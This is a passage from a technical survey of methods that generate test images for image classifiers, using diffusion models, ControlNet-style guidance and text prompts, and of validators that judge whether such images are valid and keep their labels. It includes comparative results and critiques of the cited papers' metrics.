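The diffusion model is slow on both digits and photographs. It takes about one second per digit, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the autoencoder, and about two seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 12 milliseconds for the autoencoder and 21 for the adversarial network. *GIFTbench*, the later paper by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues on the released testing tool, describes diffusion as up to ten times slower, but in these measurements it is at least 94 times slower.

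The search generates 25 images per round. On digits at the high step size, the diffusion model needed 27 rounds on average, or about 11 minutes of image generation, per reported failure. Only 12 of its 87 reported failures were true, so each true failure took about 78 minutes. The autoencoder needed more rounds but took only about one second per true failure.

Even on CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model found by far the most true failures per seed, it needed roughly 26 minutes of image generation for each true failure, compared with 15 seconds for the adversarial network. But a person would have to check only two or three of its reported failures there to find a true one, compared with about 14 of the adversarial network's. Diffusion therefore makes most sense when human time is scarcer than computing time.

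The models also differ in training time. Training on ImageNet took 42 hours for the autoencoder and 15 days for the adversarial network. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took 30 minutes, but only because the model was pretrained on a large collection of images and had to learn just two classes.

The benchmark's main limitation is that it covers only those two ImageNet classes. The diffusion model kept 86% of its valid labels on pizza and 56% on teddy bears, so results for the other 998 classes could vary widely. The classifiers were older designs, including a VGG19 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, and newer ones might be harder to fool without changing what the image shows. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also old, and a newer generator might do better.

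### HyNeA trains a new control network for every test

Weissl and colleagues designed HyNeA to avoid a long random search. It adapts ControlNet, a method for guiding a diffusion model with extra inputs, such as a person's pose. ControlNet copies part of the diffusion model and trains the copy on images paired with these inputs, while the original stays fixed. Testers rarely have such pairs, because the pairs would have to include examples of the failures they are looking for.

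HyNeA gets its instructions from the classifier under test instead:

1. It generates an image of the requested class from random noise and checks that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. It attaches a control network whose connections to the diffusion model start at zero, so that at first the network has no effect.
3. It feeds the classifier's output into the control network and generates the image again.
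4. It calculates a loss and traces it back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, to find out how to adjust the control network's weights.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the classifier makes the intended error.

The loss has two parts:

loss = pixel distance from the first image − log p(target class)

The second part of the loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.7 as the score of the wrong target class rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The first part discourages large changes while this happens. Tracing the loss through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and HyNeA discards the trained control network after each test. HyNeA also needs the classifier's gradients, which the search by Maryam and colleagues does not.

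The learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the weights, has to suit the task. Very low rates took up to 20 minutes per image, and high rates visibly damaged the pictures.

### Better images in similar time

Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet classes with three classifiers, on ten facial attributes such as glasses and smiling, and on a program that detects objects in street scenes. They compared it with Mimicry and with GIFTbench's diffusion search. The ImageNet results were:

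| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that changed the prediction | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Images that kept their label, according to people | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Classifier evaluations per test | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Seconds per test | 94 | 109 | 206 |

HyNeA always produced the error it targeted, while the other two methods often ended in an unrelated class. It needs few evaluations, but each takes almost four seconds, compared with about 0.04 for Mimicry, because it includes generating an image and tracing the loss back through the whole process. On faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds per test, compared with 52 for Mimicry.

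Human raters clearly favoured HyNeA, but there were only 20 valid responses, and agreement between raters was only fair. HyNeA used a recent diffusion model, while Mimicry used StyleGAN and GIFTbench used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so some of the gain in realism probably comes from the better generator. Ratings of each generator's unaltered images would help separate the effect of the method from that of the generator.

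The high ratings may also arise because some of HyNeA's changes are very faint. Like plain adversarial guidance, HyNeA combines the classifier's gradient with pressure to stay close to a natural image, so it could produce the same nearly invisible patterns. Such images would keep their labels and look realistic, but they would reveal little more than a pixel attack does. A tester can check for this by cropping or slightly rotating the failures, or by running them through another classifier. An error that disappears under a small rotation probably came from a faint pattern.

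On faces, HyNeA changed the targeted prediction every time, but Weissl and colleagues describe it as making an attribute appear or disappear. If it adds a realistic hat and the classifier then detects a hat, the classifier is right. The human ratings covered only ImageNet, so the number of true failures on faces is unknown.

### Errors on photographs with no original

Stable Diffusion and HyNeA generate images from random noise, so they can produce a combination of viewpoint, background and arrangement that no test photograph contains. A true failure on such an image shows that the classifier makes mistakes on detailed, natural-looking images far from those in its test set.

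In one example from the GIFTbench tool, a classifier labels several pizzas, seen from above, as trifle. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it confuses the pizzas' colours and textures with those of the dessert's cream and red berries. If so, the classifier relies too much on colour and texture and too little on shape. Four selected pictures can't confirm this, but a developer could test it on photographs of real pizzas taken from above and from the side, with and without red and white toppings.

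A generated image that lies far from the test set may expose a gap in that set or just be a bad image. When Weissl and colleagues compared images of pizzas and teddy bears from the three methods with real ImageNet photographs, the most distant images also tended to be the ones that people found unrealistic or unclear.

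## Generating tests from text descriptions

A text-to-image model generates images from a written prompt, so a tester can vary the images by editing the prompt instead of the latent vectors. To find out whether a classifier recognises dragonflies indoors, the tester asks for "a photo of a dragonfly in a kitchen" and runs the classifier on the result. The tester knows from the start what was meant to change, whereas after a search over starting noise or an edit to one StyleGAN channel, someone has to look at the images to find out what changed. However, the tester can only try changes that can be put into words, and some, such as an unusual arrangement of shapes, are hard to describe in a prompt.

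### From a caption to a test image

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, let a language model write the sentences. Their "Goldilocks zone" lies between pixel changes too small to see and drastic changes such as replacing photographs with sketches. The method takes the label of an existing test image, such as "dragonfly", and proceeds as follows:

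1. It puts the label into a template, "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, proposes ten new captions with one change each. It can add another subject to the scene, change an adjective that describes the dragonfly, or change the context, such as the setting or the weather. The word "dragonfly" has to stay.
3. A second language model scores how fluent each caption is, and the program discards the awkward ones.
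4. SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, draws one image for each remaining caption.
5. An object detector looks for a dragonfly in each image, and the program discards the images where it finds none. In the paper's example, it rejects a picture in which the dragonfly is hard to see against a turtle.
6. ResNet-50, an older and weaker classifier, classifies the remaining images. The program selects the caption whose image gives the highest loss, −log p(dragonfly), which is the image with the lowest score for "dragonfly".

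In the example, the winning edit puts the dragonfly in front of a blurred pond. The program keeps that phrase fixed and repeats steps 2 to 6 with the longer caption. The second round adds "tiny orbiting planets", and the third places the dragonfly on a porcelain teacup. Sivakumar and colleagues call the number of rounds the depth and stop at three.

The fluency score is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

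perplexity = (product of the probabilities of the n words)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how natural a caption's wording is. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, for example, have a product of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10. The program discards captions that score 80 or more, but a fluent sentence can still describe an impossible scene. The first-round instructions specify edits that are unusual but physically plausible. Later rounds specify only a highly distinct element to "further distract the scene", so images from those rounds are less likely to resemble anything the classifier will encounter in use.

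### Accuracy falls with every added phrase

Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method on five collections of images, which cover general objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. Classifier accuracy fell by about 45%. The table shows the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers when different text-to-image models draw the captions:

| Text-to-image model | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
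|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0% | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3% | 40.5% | 21.3% |

After three rounds, the Goldilocks images were also harder for classifiers than two test sets that people had helped to assemble. ImageNet-A contains real photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Classifiers averaged 27.13% accuracy on it and 22.62% on Goldilocks images of the same classes. On *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of generated images, they averaged 19.69%, compared with 11.77% on the matching Goldilocks images. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better test, because classifiers would also score low on images labelled "dragonfly" that contain no dragonfly.

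The failures carry over to classifiers that took no part in the selection. Sivakumar and colleagues selected captions with each of six classifiers, and the resulting images were always hard for the others. The hardest edits were often the same across the six. For example, all six selected the same 569 images with a hot-air balloon, and three further classifiers were 11.9 points less accurate on these than on other versions of the same tests.

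It is unclear which images the accuracy figures cover. Selecting one image per round would give at most 29,850 ImageNet tests from the 9,950 starting images, but the paper reports 178,170, so the figures seem to include every image that passed the detector. If so, the captions from earlier rounds were selected for difficulty but the images from the last round were not, which makes the fall in accuracy more impressive.

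### Earlier searches with words

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edited real photographs. One model wrote a caption for the photo, another changed a single aspect of the caption, and Stable Diffusion redrew the photo to match, changing as little else as possible. In one example, a classifier recognised a dog sled when huskies pulled it but not when schnauzers did. Across 15 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of four classifiers fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points.

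Each LANCE test has an original photograph for comparison, so a failure is easier to trace to the edit. A Goldilocks test for ImageNet shares only its label with the source photograph, because all tests for a class, such as dragonfly, start from the same caption. But LANCE is slow. In a comparison by Sivakumar and colleagues, it took 19.35 minutes per image for one round of edits, while their own method took 1.68 minutes for three rounds.

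In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues looked for whole groups of images that a classifier gets wrong. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Like CIT4DNN, their program used a covering array, so 1,230 prompts covered every combination of any three features. It generated 16 images for each prompt and ranked the prompts by the classifier's median score.

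One of the worst prompts asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of these images as snowplows. ViT-B/16 did so for 300 of 1,000 images, although changing any one of the features alone did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides whether the vehicle has a plow. A method that changes one feature at a time, such as LANCE or DETECT, could miss an error like this.

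ImageNet-D combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that four classifiers all got wrong, then had people check them, which left 4,835. In one, a classifier mistook a plunger on a badminton court for a tennis racket. The classifier ResNet101 scored 67.66% on ImageNet and 12.64% on ImageNet-D.

Most of that fall in accuracy comes from how the images were selected. Before selection, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, correctly labelled about 94% to 96% of the generated images, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues also selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, and one version of CLIP scored lower on these (11.09%) than on ImageNet-D (21.9%). ImageNet-D is a useful collection of difficult examples, but its accuracy figures give little idea of how often classifiers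 fail on unusual backgrounds.

### Tests that follow written requirements

A developer may want to check a specific rule instead of searching for any error. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) starts from requirements written in a fixed form, such as "If the digit is a 7 and is very thick, then the classifier shall label it as 7". The "if" part, or precondition, describes the images to generate, and the "then" part serves as the test oracle.

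A general text-to-image model often draws such images in the wrong style, for example as if a self-driving car's camera were mounted at the wrong height. The program therefore fine-tunes the model separately for each requirement, using the training images that meet that requirement's precondition. Automatic checks found that 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions.

The oracle can also accept more than one class. For a picture of an animal with six legs, antennae and an exoskeleton, any kind of insect counts as correct. Three accurate ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for four requirements of this kind. The failures may be more serious than ordinary errors, because confusing two species of beetle would not count as a failure.

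Requirements also make a passing test easier to interpret. The Goldilocks search moves towards captions that are difficult for a classifier, whereas Mozumder and colleagues generate 1,000 images for a requirement without selecting for difficulty. Their pass rate therefore estimates how well the classifier handles that kind of image, provided the generated images match the requirement.

### Was the object in the picture?

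An expected label taken from a prompt is wrong if the model doesn't draw the requested object. Sivakumar and colleagues use the detector to catch such images. To check it, they generated images without the detector, asked seven people to judge about 100 each, and then compared the detector's decisions with the human answers. The two agreed on 521 of 699 images. The detector passed 79 images that lacked the object and rejected 99 that contained it.

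The main text calls the resulting 84% "recall", the share of images containing the object that the detector passed. The supplement calls it "precision", the share of passed images that contained the object. Precision is the more plausible reading, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected only one image. If 84% is the precision, the counts imply roughly these numbers:

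| | Object present, according to people | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector passed the image | 415 | 79 |
| Detector rejected the image | 99 | 106 |

About 74% of the images contained the object before any filtering, so the detector raised the share by only about ten points. It rejected little more than half of the images without the object, and nearly half of the images it rejected did contain the object.

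The search may make this worse by drifting towards captions for which SDXL tends to leave the dragonfly out. At an error rate of 16%, a round with five accepted images has a 58% chance of including at least one without the object (1 − 0.84⁵), if the errors are independent. ResNet-50 will probably give that image the highest loss, so its caption goes into the next round.

Missing objects can't easily explain the whole result. If 16% of the accepted images at each depth lacked the object, they would account for at most 16 points of the 53-point drop in accuracy between the first and third rounds. But the human study combined all three depths, so the share could be higher at depth three. Separate counts for each depth would help show whether it is.

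The same problem could explain much more of the drop in accuracy measured with LANCE. People judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 images. If the label no longer fit the other 5%, this alone could account for about four points of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop, since ResNet-50 classified 80% of the originals correctly. One such edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in an image labelled "space bar".

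Failures on other classifiers don't show whether the classifier or the image generator is at fault either, because every classifier should fail to find a dragonfly in an image that doesn't contain one. Another classifier's success is more informative. Metzen and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, labelled only 1% of the orange minivans as snowplows, which suggests that most of the images did show recognisable minivans. Ranking prompts by their median score also helps, because a few bad images among 16 can't change the median much.

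RBT4DNN shows how a faulty generator can produce false failures. One requirement said that a driving network should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within ten metres ahead. The network failed 11.3% of these tests, but all 30 failing images that people inspected had a vehicle within that distance. After Mozumder and colleagues removed images with vehicles slightly more than ten metres ahead from the generator's training set, the network failed one of 1,000 tests, and that image also violated the precondition.

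The paper nevertheless gives a false positive rate of only 11.3% for the original tests because it uses this formula:

false positive rate = share of failing images that break the precondition × share of tests that fail

Here the result is 100% × 11.3% = 11.3%. A developer deciding whether to investigate a failure needs the 100% figure, so the paper's general claim that false positive rates were below 11.5% should not reassure them about any particular failure.

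Automatic filters that remove invalid images can also hide a classifier's weaknesses. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compared two such filters with human labels. The first used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its class name, and removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the class but also 36% of those that did. The second combined four similarity checks and removed 88% and 12%, respectively. The CLIP filter tended to reject difficult images, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

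### Generator artefacts

Even if the dragonfly is present, the classifier may react to how the generator renders it. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites evidence that barely noticeable artefacts can damage the details that distinguish similar classes, such as the markings of related birds. Convolutional networks may be especially sensitive to such artefacts because they tend to rely on texture.

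The simplest control is to generate images without the edits. Sivakumar and colleagues found that pictures of ImageNet classes generated from the plain template lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, and sometimes raised it. Prabhu and colleagues rebuilt their photographs without changing the captions, and ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 79.86%. But Dünkel and colleagues, using an older version of Stable Diffusion, found that ResNet-50 correctly labelled 68% of their plain images, compared with 74% after they adapted the prompts to make the images look more like ImageNet. Testers therefore need to run this control for each generator.

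It also leaves a gap, because a model that draws a dragonfly well on its own may distort it when the caption also asks for planets and a teacup. Changing the text-to-image model helps rule out artefacts peculiar to SDXL, and accuracy fell steeply with all three models in the table above. But after one edit, accuracy was 16 points lower with PixArt-Σ than with SDXL, so the choice of generator affects the result. A stronger control would be to show people only the three-edit images and ask whether the object looks normal.

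Real photographs are the best check on a weakness found with generated images. Metzen and colleagues found 16 that matched the orange minivan prompt, and their classifiers labelled six to eight of them as snowplows. The weakness is therefore real, but the generated images were a poor guide to how often it occurs. ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on 1% of the generated images and on six of the 16 photographs.

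### Errors that a developer can put into words

Failures on text-based tests suggest that some classifiers rely on the background, as with the snowy forest or the badminton court, and that others rely on surface appearance. For example, one classifier recognised a howler monkey in a photograph but called it a chimpanzee when LANCE edited the image to show the monkey as a sculpture.

The third is reliance on other objects in the picture, such as the huskies in front of the sled. In a smaller experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues, adding another subject lowered accuracy more than changing an adjective or the context. These failures need the most careful interpretation, because an ImageNet classifier has to choose one label even when the picture shows two of its classes. Mozumder and colleagues found that three classifiers often labelled insects on flowers as "daisy" or "cardoon". If a moth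 sits on a large daisy, "daisy" is a reasonable answer. "Balloon" is also an ImageNet class, so some of the failures with hot-air balloons may have the same explanation. A developer could accept either label or crop the image to the object that matters.

Developers can also use the prompt to decide what data to collect. If a classifier fails on rear views of orange minivans in snow, they can look for such photographs. Training on generated images may also help. Zhang and colleagues gave a small classifier extra training on generated images with varied backgrounds, textures and materials, and its accuracy on ObjectNet, a difficult set of real photographs, rose from 21.51% to 26.12%. The same number of additional ImageNet photographs raised it to 24.78%.

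When a Goldilocks caption contains three edits, the developer first has to find out which phrase matters, for example by removing the pond, the planets and the teacup in turn and generating several images each time.

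## Checking that a generated image is valid and keeps its label

A reported failure is a true failure only if the image is valid and still shows the class of its seed. People can judge both, but one run of a generator can produce thousands of images, so researchers have written programs to do some of the checking. Most of these programs measure something slightly different from validity or label preservation.

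### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Validity and label preservation depend on what a person sees in the image. Realism depends on whether the image resembles something the classifier could meet in use, and closeness to the training data on whether it has the same visual characteristics as the images the classifier learned from. Here are four images that a generator might make from a white handwritten 7 on a black background, when all the training digits look like that too:

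| Image | Valid | Realistic | Close to the training data | Keeps its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 in pencil on squared paper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ordinary white 9 on black | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 7 made of floating soap bubbles | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A smudge from a slipping pen | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Closeness to the training data is the easiest of the four to measure automatically, so many validators use it as a substitute for validity. Such a validator would reject the pencilled 7, which is a useful test, and accept the 9, which causes a false failure if the oracle's label is still 7.

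### How DAIV and SelfOracle set their thresholds

DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) and SelfOracle both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder reconstructs images well if they resemble those training images and badly if they don't, so both programs reject an image if its reconstruction is too poor. They differ mainly in how they decide whether a reconstruction is too poor.

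Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced DAIV. Its decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel, and the program calculates how probable the original image is under those values. To set the threshold, the tester supplies a second, foreign collection of images of the same size but with different subjects, such as clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

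F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of rejected images that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign images that the program rejects. Suppose there are 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothing. A threshold that rejects 90 pictures of clothing and two digits has a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.90 and an F-measure of 0.94. A stricter threshold that rejects 99 pictures of clothing and five digits has an F-measure of 0.97, so DAIV would choose it. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, the chosen threshold wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures.

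*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a program designed to warn a self-driving car about unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle needs no foreign images. It calculates the mean squared difference between each training image and its reconstruction, and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of normal images that the program may reject, and the curve gives the matching threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has a mean error of about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.065 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 0.086 for a rate of 0.01%.

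The false-alarm rate describes only normal images, so it doesn't measure how many foreign or meaningless images will pass. Setting a lower rate lets more of them through.

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, and judged 42% of them invalid on average. That figure depends heavily on the generative model behind the validator. With the autoencoder, DAIV rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's digits for any classifier. When they replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, DAIV rejected all of them. DLFuzz's developers had found that all its images kept their class, so both rejection rates probably reflect distance from the training data more than validity.

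### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They ran five generators on handwritten digits and house numbers, and all of these except DeepJanus on ImageNet photographs. They collected 100 misclassified images per generator for each digit dataset and 20 per generator for ImageNet.

The 220 assessors came from a crowdsourcing platform, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or answered that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, they chose among the expected class, the class the classifier predicted, another real object and no real object. Each survey also contained one very easy image to catch people who answered at random.

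In the table, "agreed" is the share of images that both assessors accepted or both rejected. The share of valid images is calculated among the agreed images, and the share of kept labels among the valid ones. The last column is the number of images multiplied by these three shares, so its values are approximate.

| Dataset and tool | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | Assessors agreed | Valid | Kept label | True failures |
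|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 93% | 81% | 92% | 69 of 100 |
| Digits, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 of 100 |
| Digits, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 of 100 |
| Digits, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 of 100 |
| Digits, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% | 89 of 100 |
| House numbers, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 68% | 77% | 79% | 41 of 100 |
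| House numbers, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 of 100 |
| House numbers, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 of 100 |
| House numbers, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 of 100 |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 76% | 61% | 9% | 4 of 100 |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 17 of 20 |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 of 20 |
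| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 of 20 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and matched the human verdict on 78%. This is less impressive than Riccio and Tonella suggest in calling it a good match, because people accepted most of the images too. A program that accepted everything would have matched the assessors on about 90% of the 914 images on which they agreed, compared with 81% for SelfOracle and 70% for DAIV.

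Of the 95 images that the assessors agreed were invalid, DAIV rejected only 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these correct rejections came from DeepJanus's house numbers, where the validators rejected almost every image. Of the 65 invalid images outside that set, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

### Six true failures in a hundred

SINVAD's house numbers show how much the label matters. Both validators accepted all 100 images. The two assessors agreed about 74 of them and accepted 67, or 90%, as valid. Only 9% of those still showed the seed's digit:

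0.74 × 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.06

About six of the 100 reported failures were therefore confirmed as real. Most of the others looked like valid house numbers but showed a different digit from the one the oracle expected. A validator that checks closeness to the training data can't catch these label changes, because a clear 1 is just as typical of that data as a clear 5.

Riccio and Tonella discarded the 26 images on which the assessors disagreed, so the paper's percentages exclude them. The total number of true failures could be anywhere from six to 32 out of 100, depending on how many of those 26 were true failures. Maryam and colleagues counted such images against the generator, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

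The generators may not have caused all of the lost labels. DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly, yet people gave only half of its valid house numbers their original label. House-number photographs are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of the originals too. Showing the assessors the unaltered seeds would have helped to check this. Hard-to-read originals can't fully explain why SINVAD kept only 9% of its labels, however, since DLFuzz kept 50% under the same conditions.

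*VLTest* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, defines a wrong-looking answer as only a "candidate" until an automated oracle has established that the input is valid and the expected answer is unchanged. It also checks combined changes separately, because altering the image and the question together can change the expected answer even when neither alteration does so alone. The same caution applies to a digit that a tool has both rotated and thickened.

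### Why autoencoders and people disagree

An autoencoder learns to rebuild the patterns that are common in its training images, and the reconstruction error adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between an image and its rebuilt version. Neither the learning nor the error depends directly on whether the image shows something recognisable.

This explains why the validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. The autoencoder was trained on colour photographs of number plates, which contained few stark outlines, so it reconstructed such outlines badly. DAIV rejected all 100 images and SelfOracle rejected 99, while people accepted 46 of the 76 on which they agreed. The validators were wrong about those 46, but the tester lost few useful tests because only about four of them had kept their label.

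On ImageNet, SINVAD produced some images with convincing textures and edges that did not form any object. Both validators accepted all 20 SINVAD images. The assessors agreed on only ten and rejected four of those. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns edges, colours and textures that can rebuild almost any picture, including a meaningless one.

DAIV had a further problem on ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces as the foreign collection because faces seemed different enough from ImageNet's classes. But faces have much the same edges and textures as other photographs, so the autoencoder rebuilt many of them well too, and no threshold separated the two collections cleanly. A foreign collection needs different visual features as well as different subjects, and one may be hard to find for a dataset as broad as ImageNet.

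The validators did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. The assessors agreed that 75 were readable and 18 were not. Both validators accepted all 18 unreadable digits, while DAIV rejected 65 of the readable ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely black or white, and such plain images are probably easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. A readable digit on a grey background is harder. If 600 of an image's 784 pixels are background with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as black, the mean squared error rises by 600 × 0.04 / 784 ≈ 0.03, even though the digit is still readable.

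Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images as well, so that they don't reject images for harmless noise. That should help with DLFuzz's digits, but it would not help a validator recognise a patchwork or detect that a 5 has become a 1.

### One digit and one kind of food

To keep the experiments manageable, Riccio and Tonella tested only one class per dataset: the digit 5 for handwritten digits and house numbers, and pizza for ImageNet. The table is weak evidence of how the tools would do on other classes. A small change to its outline can turn a 5 into a 6 or an 8, whereas a 1 or a 0 might keep its label more often. Pizza has a distinctive texture that survives many alterations.

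The ImageNet samples are also very small. All 20 of the pizza images from Feature Perturbations were rated valid, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 83%. SINVAD's 83% for kept labels is based on only six valid images. The averages of 84% and 78% still give ImageNet the same weight as each of the other two datasets.

The tools had no time limit, so the study can't show which finds true failures fastest. The large differences between tools on the same dataset are better evidence, particularly the 9% for SINVAD and DeepJanus on house numbers.

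### Asking people about the doubtful images

Another way to check is to compare each generated image with its original. The simplest comparison counts the changed pixels or measures how much they changed, but this doesn't show whether the image is still readable. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten 1. Erasing most of the digit can change fewer pixels than rotating and enlarging it, yet only the rotated digit is still readable.

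Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels, is not a sufficient check either. Merabishvili and colleagues required their boundary tests to meet limits on both SSIM and pixel distance before people saw them, but their two assessors still rejected 14 of the 25 digits made without truncation. Similarity to a seed also doesn't help when the seed itself is unreadable, which can happen when a generative model produces it.

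Perceptual distances compare the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, so they are less sensitive to small shifts and noise. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined several of these with SSIM, an autoencoder's error and other measures, 13 in all. Their tool, HiL-TV, uses active learning, where a program chooses when to ask a person for help:

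1. A person labels some of the image pairs, for example 10%, as valid or invalid.
2. The program trains a small classifier to predict these answers from the 13 measures.
3. It accepts its own predictions wherever its confidence is above a set level, such as 95%.
4. It shows the person a random batch of the remaining pairs, retrains on the answers and returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

They tested it on photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea, to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. Experts checked that a cracked insulator in the original was still cracked in the altered version, so a valid pair here also had to keep its label. The other dataset contained small photographs with changes such as frost and altered contrast. A pair was valid if people gave the same answer for both images when asked whether each showed a car.

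| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Share of pairs labelled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power lines | 99% | 43.0% |
| Small photographs | 96% | 48.8% |
| Small photographs | 99% | 82.1% |

These accuracies include the pairs that a person labelled, which automatically count as correct. For the small photographs at 96%, all the errors fall in the 51.2% of pairs that the program decided alone, so its accuracy on those pairs was about 92% (1 − 4/51.2). Accepting every pair would have been right for 80.7% of the whole dataset, so the program helps, but a tester who needs 99% accuracy on such images still has to label most of them.

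For the power-line images, Ghobari and colleagues also correlated each of the 13 measures with the human verdicts. The correlation was 0.78 for similarity between network features but only 0.02 for the autoencoder's error. They suspect that their autoencoder's design did not suit the dataset. If so, needing a new design for every dataset would be a practical disadvantage.

HiL-TV compares each test image with its original, so it can check mutated photographs but not images generated from a prompt or from random noise. Its task was also easier than it would be in practice, because Ghobari and colleagues dropped the roughly 13% of power-line images on which their labellers disagreed, and these were probably the hardest to judge.

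A vision-language model can check an image without comparing it to an original. *SafeFix* (2025) generates extra training images and uses two such models to check whether each image has the requested attribute and still shows an object of the original class. It keeps only images that pass every check. This tests the label directly, unlike DAIV and SelfOracle. Object detectors are also used to check images generated from prompts, and their errors show why any automatic check should be compared with a sample of human answers.

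### What DeepWalk proves

Yuan and colleagues designed their tool, DeepWalk, to try to avoid generating invalid images rather than filter them out by appearance. They define validity as the share of generated images that lie on the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that real images occupy. Gaps separate the parts of the manifold that hold different classes. If a generative model covers several classes with one continuous latent space, some latent vectors must map to those gaps, and the resulting images are meaningless.

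Images change quickly in such a crossing, so a small step in the latent space has a large effect. DeepWalk measures this sensitivity by adding up the squares of the derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number. The theorem states that discarding the most sensitive images raises the share of valid ones:

new share = (α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)

Here α is the original share of valid images, τ is the share of all images that the program discards, and p is the share of all images that are both discarded and invalid. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are valid and the program discards the 100 most sensitive, 60 of which are invalid. Then 760 of the remaining 900 are valid, or 84%. Discarding 100 images at random would remove about 20 invalid ones and leave the valid share at about 80%.

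The result depends on sensitive images being invalid more often than the rest, a premise Yuan and colleagues take from earlier theoretical and experimental work. If the premise holds, the improvement follows from simple arithmetic. The result does not guarantee that any particular image is valid, or that a person would recognise every image that lies on the manifold according to the theory.

In practice the filter also had little effect. DeepWalk discards an altered image only if it is more sensitive than every seed, and this removed less than 1% of images. Even if all of those were invalid, removing them would raise the share of valid images from, say, 80% to less than 81%. Any validity DeepWalk achieves must therefore come mostly from its adversarial network, which treats each class separately and takes the class label as an input. This should also help to preserve labels, but the theorem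 does not cover label preservation.

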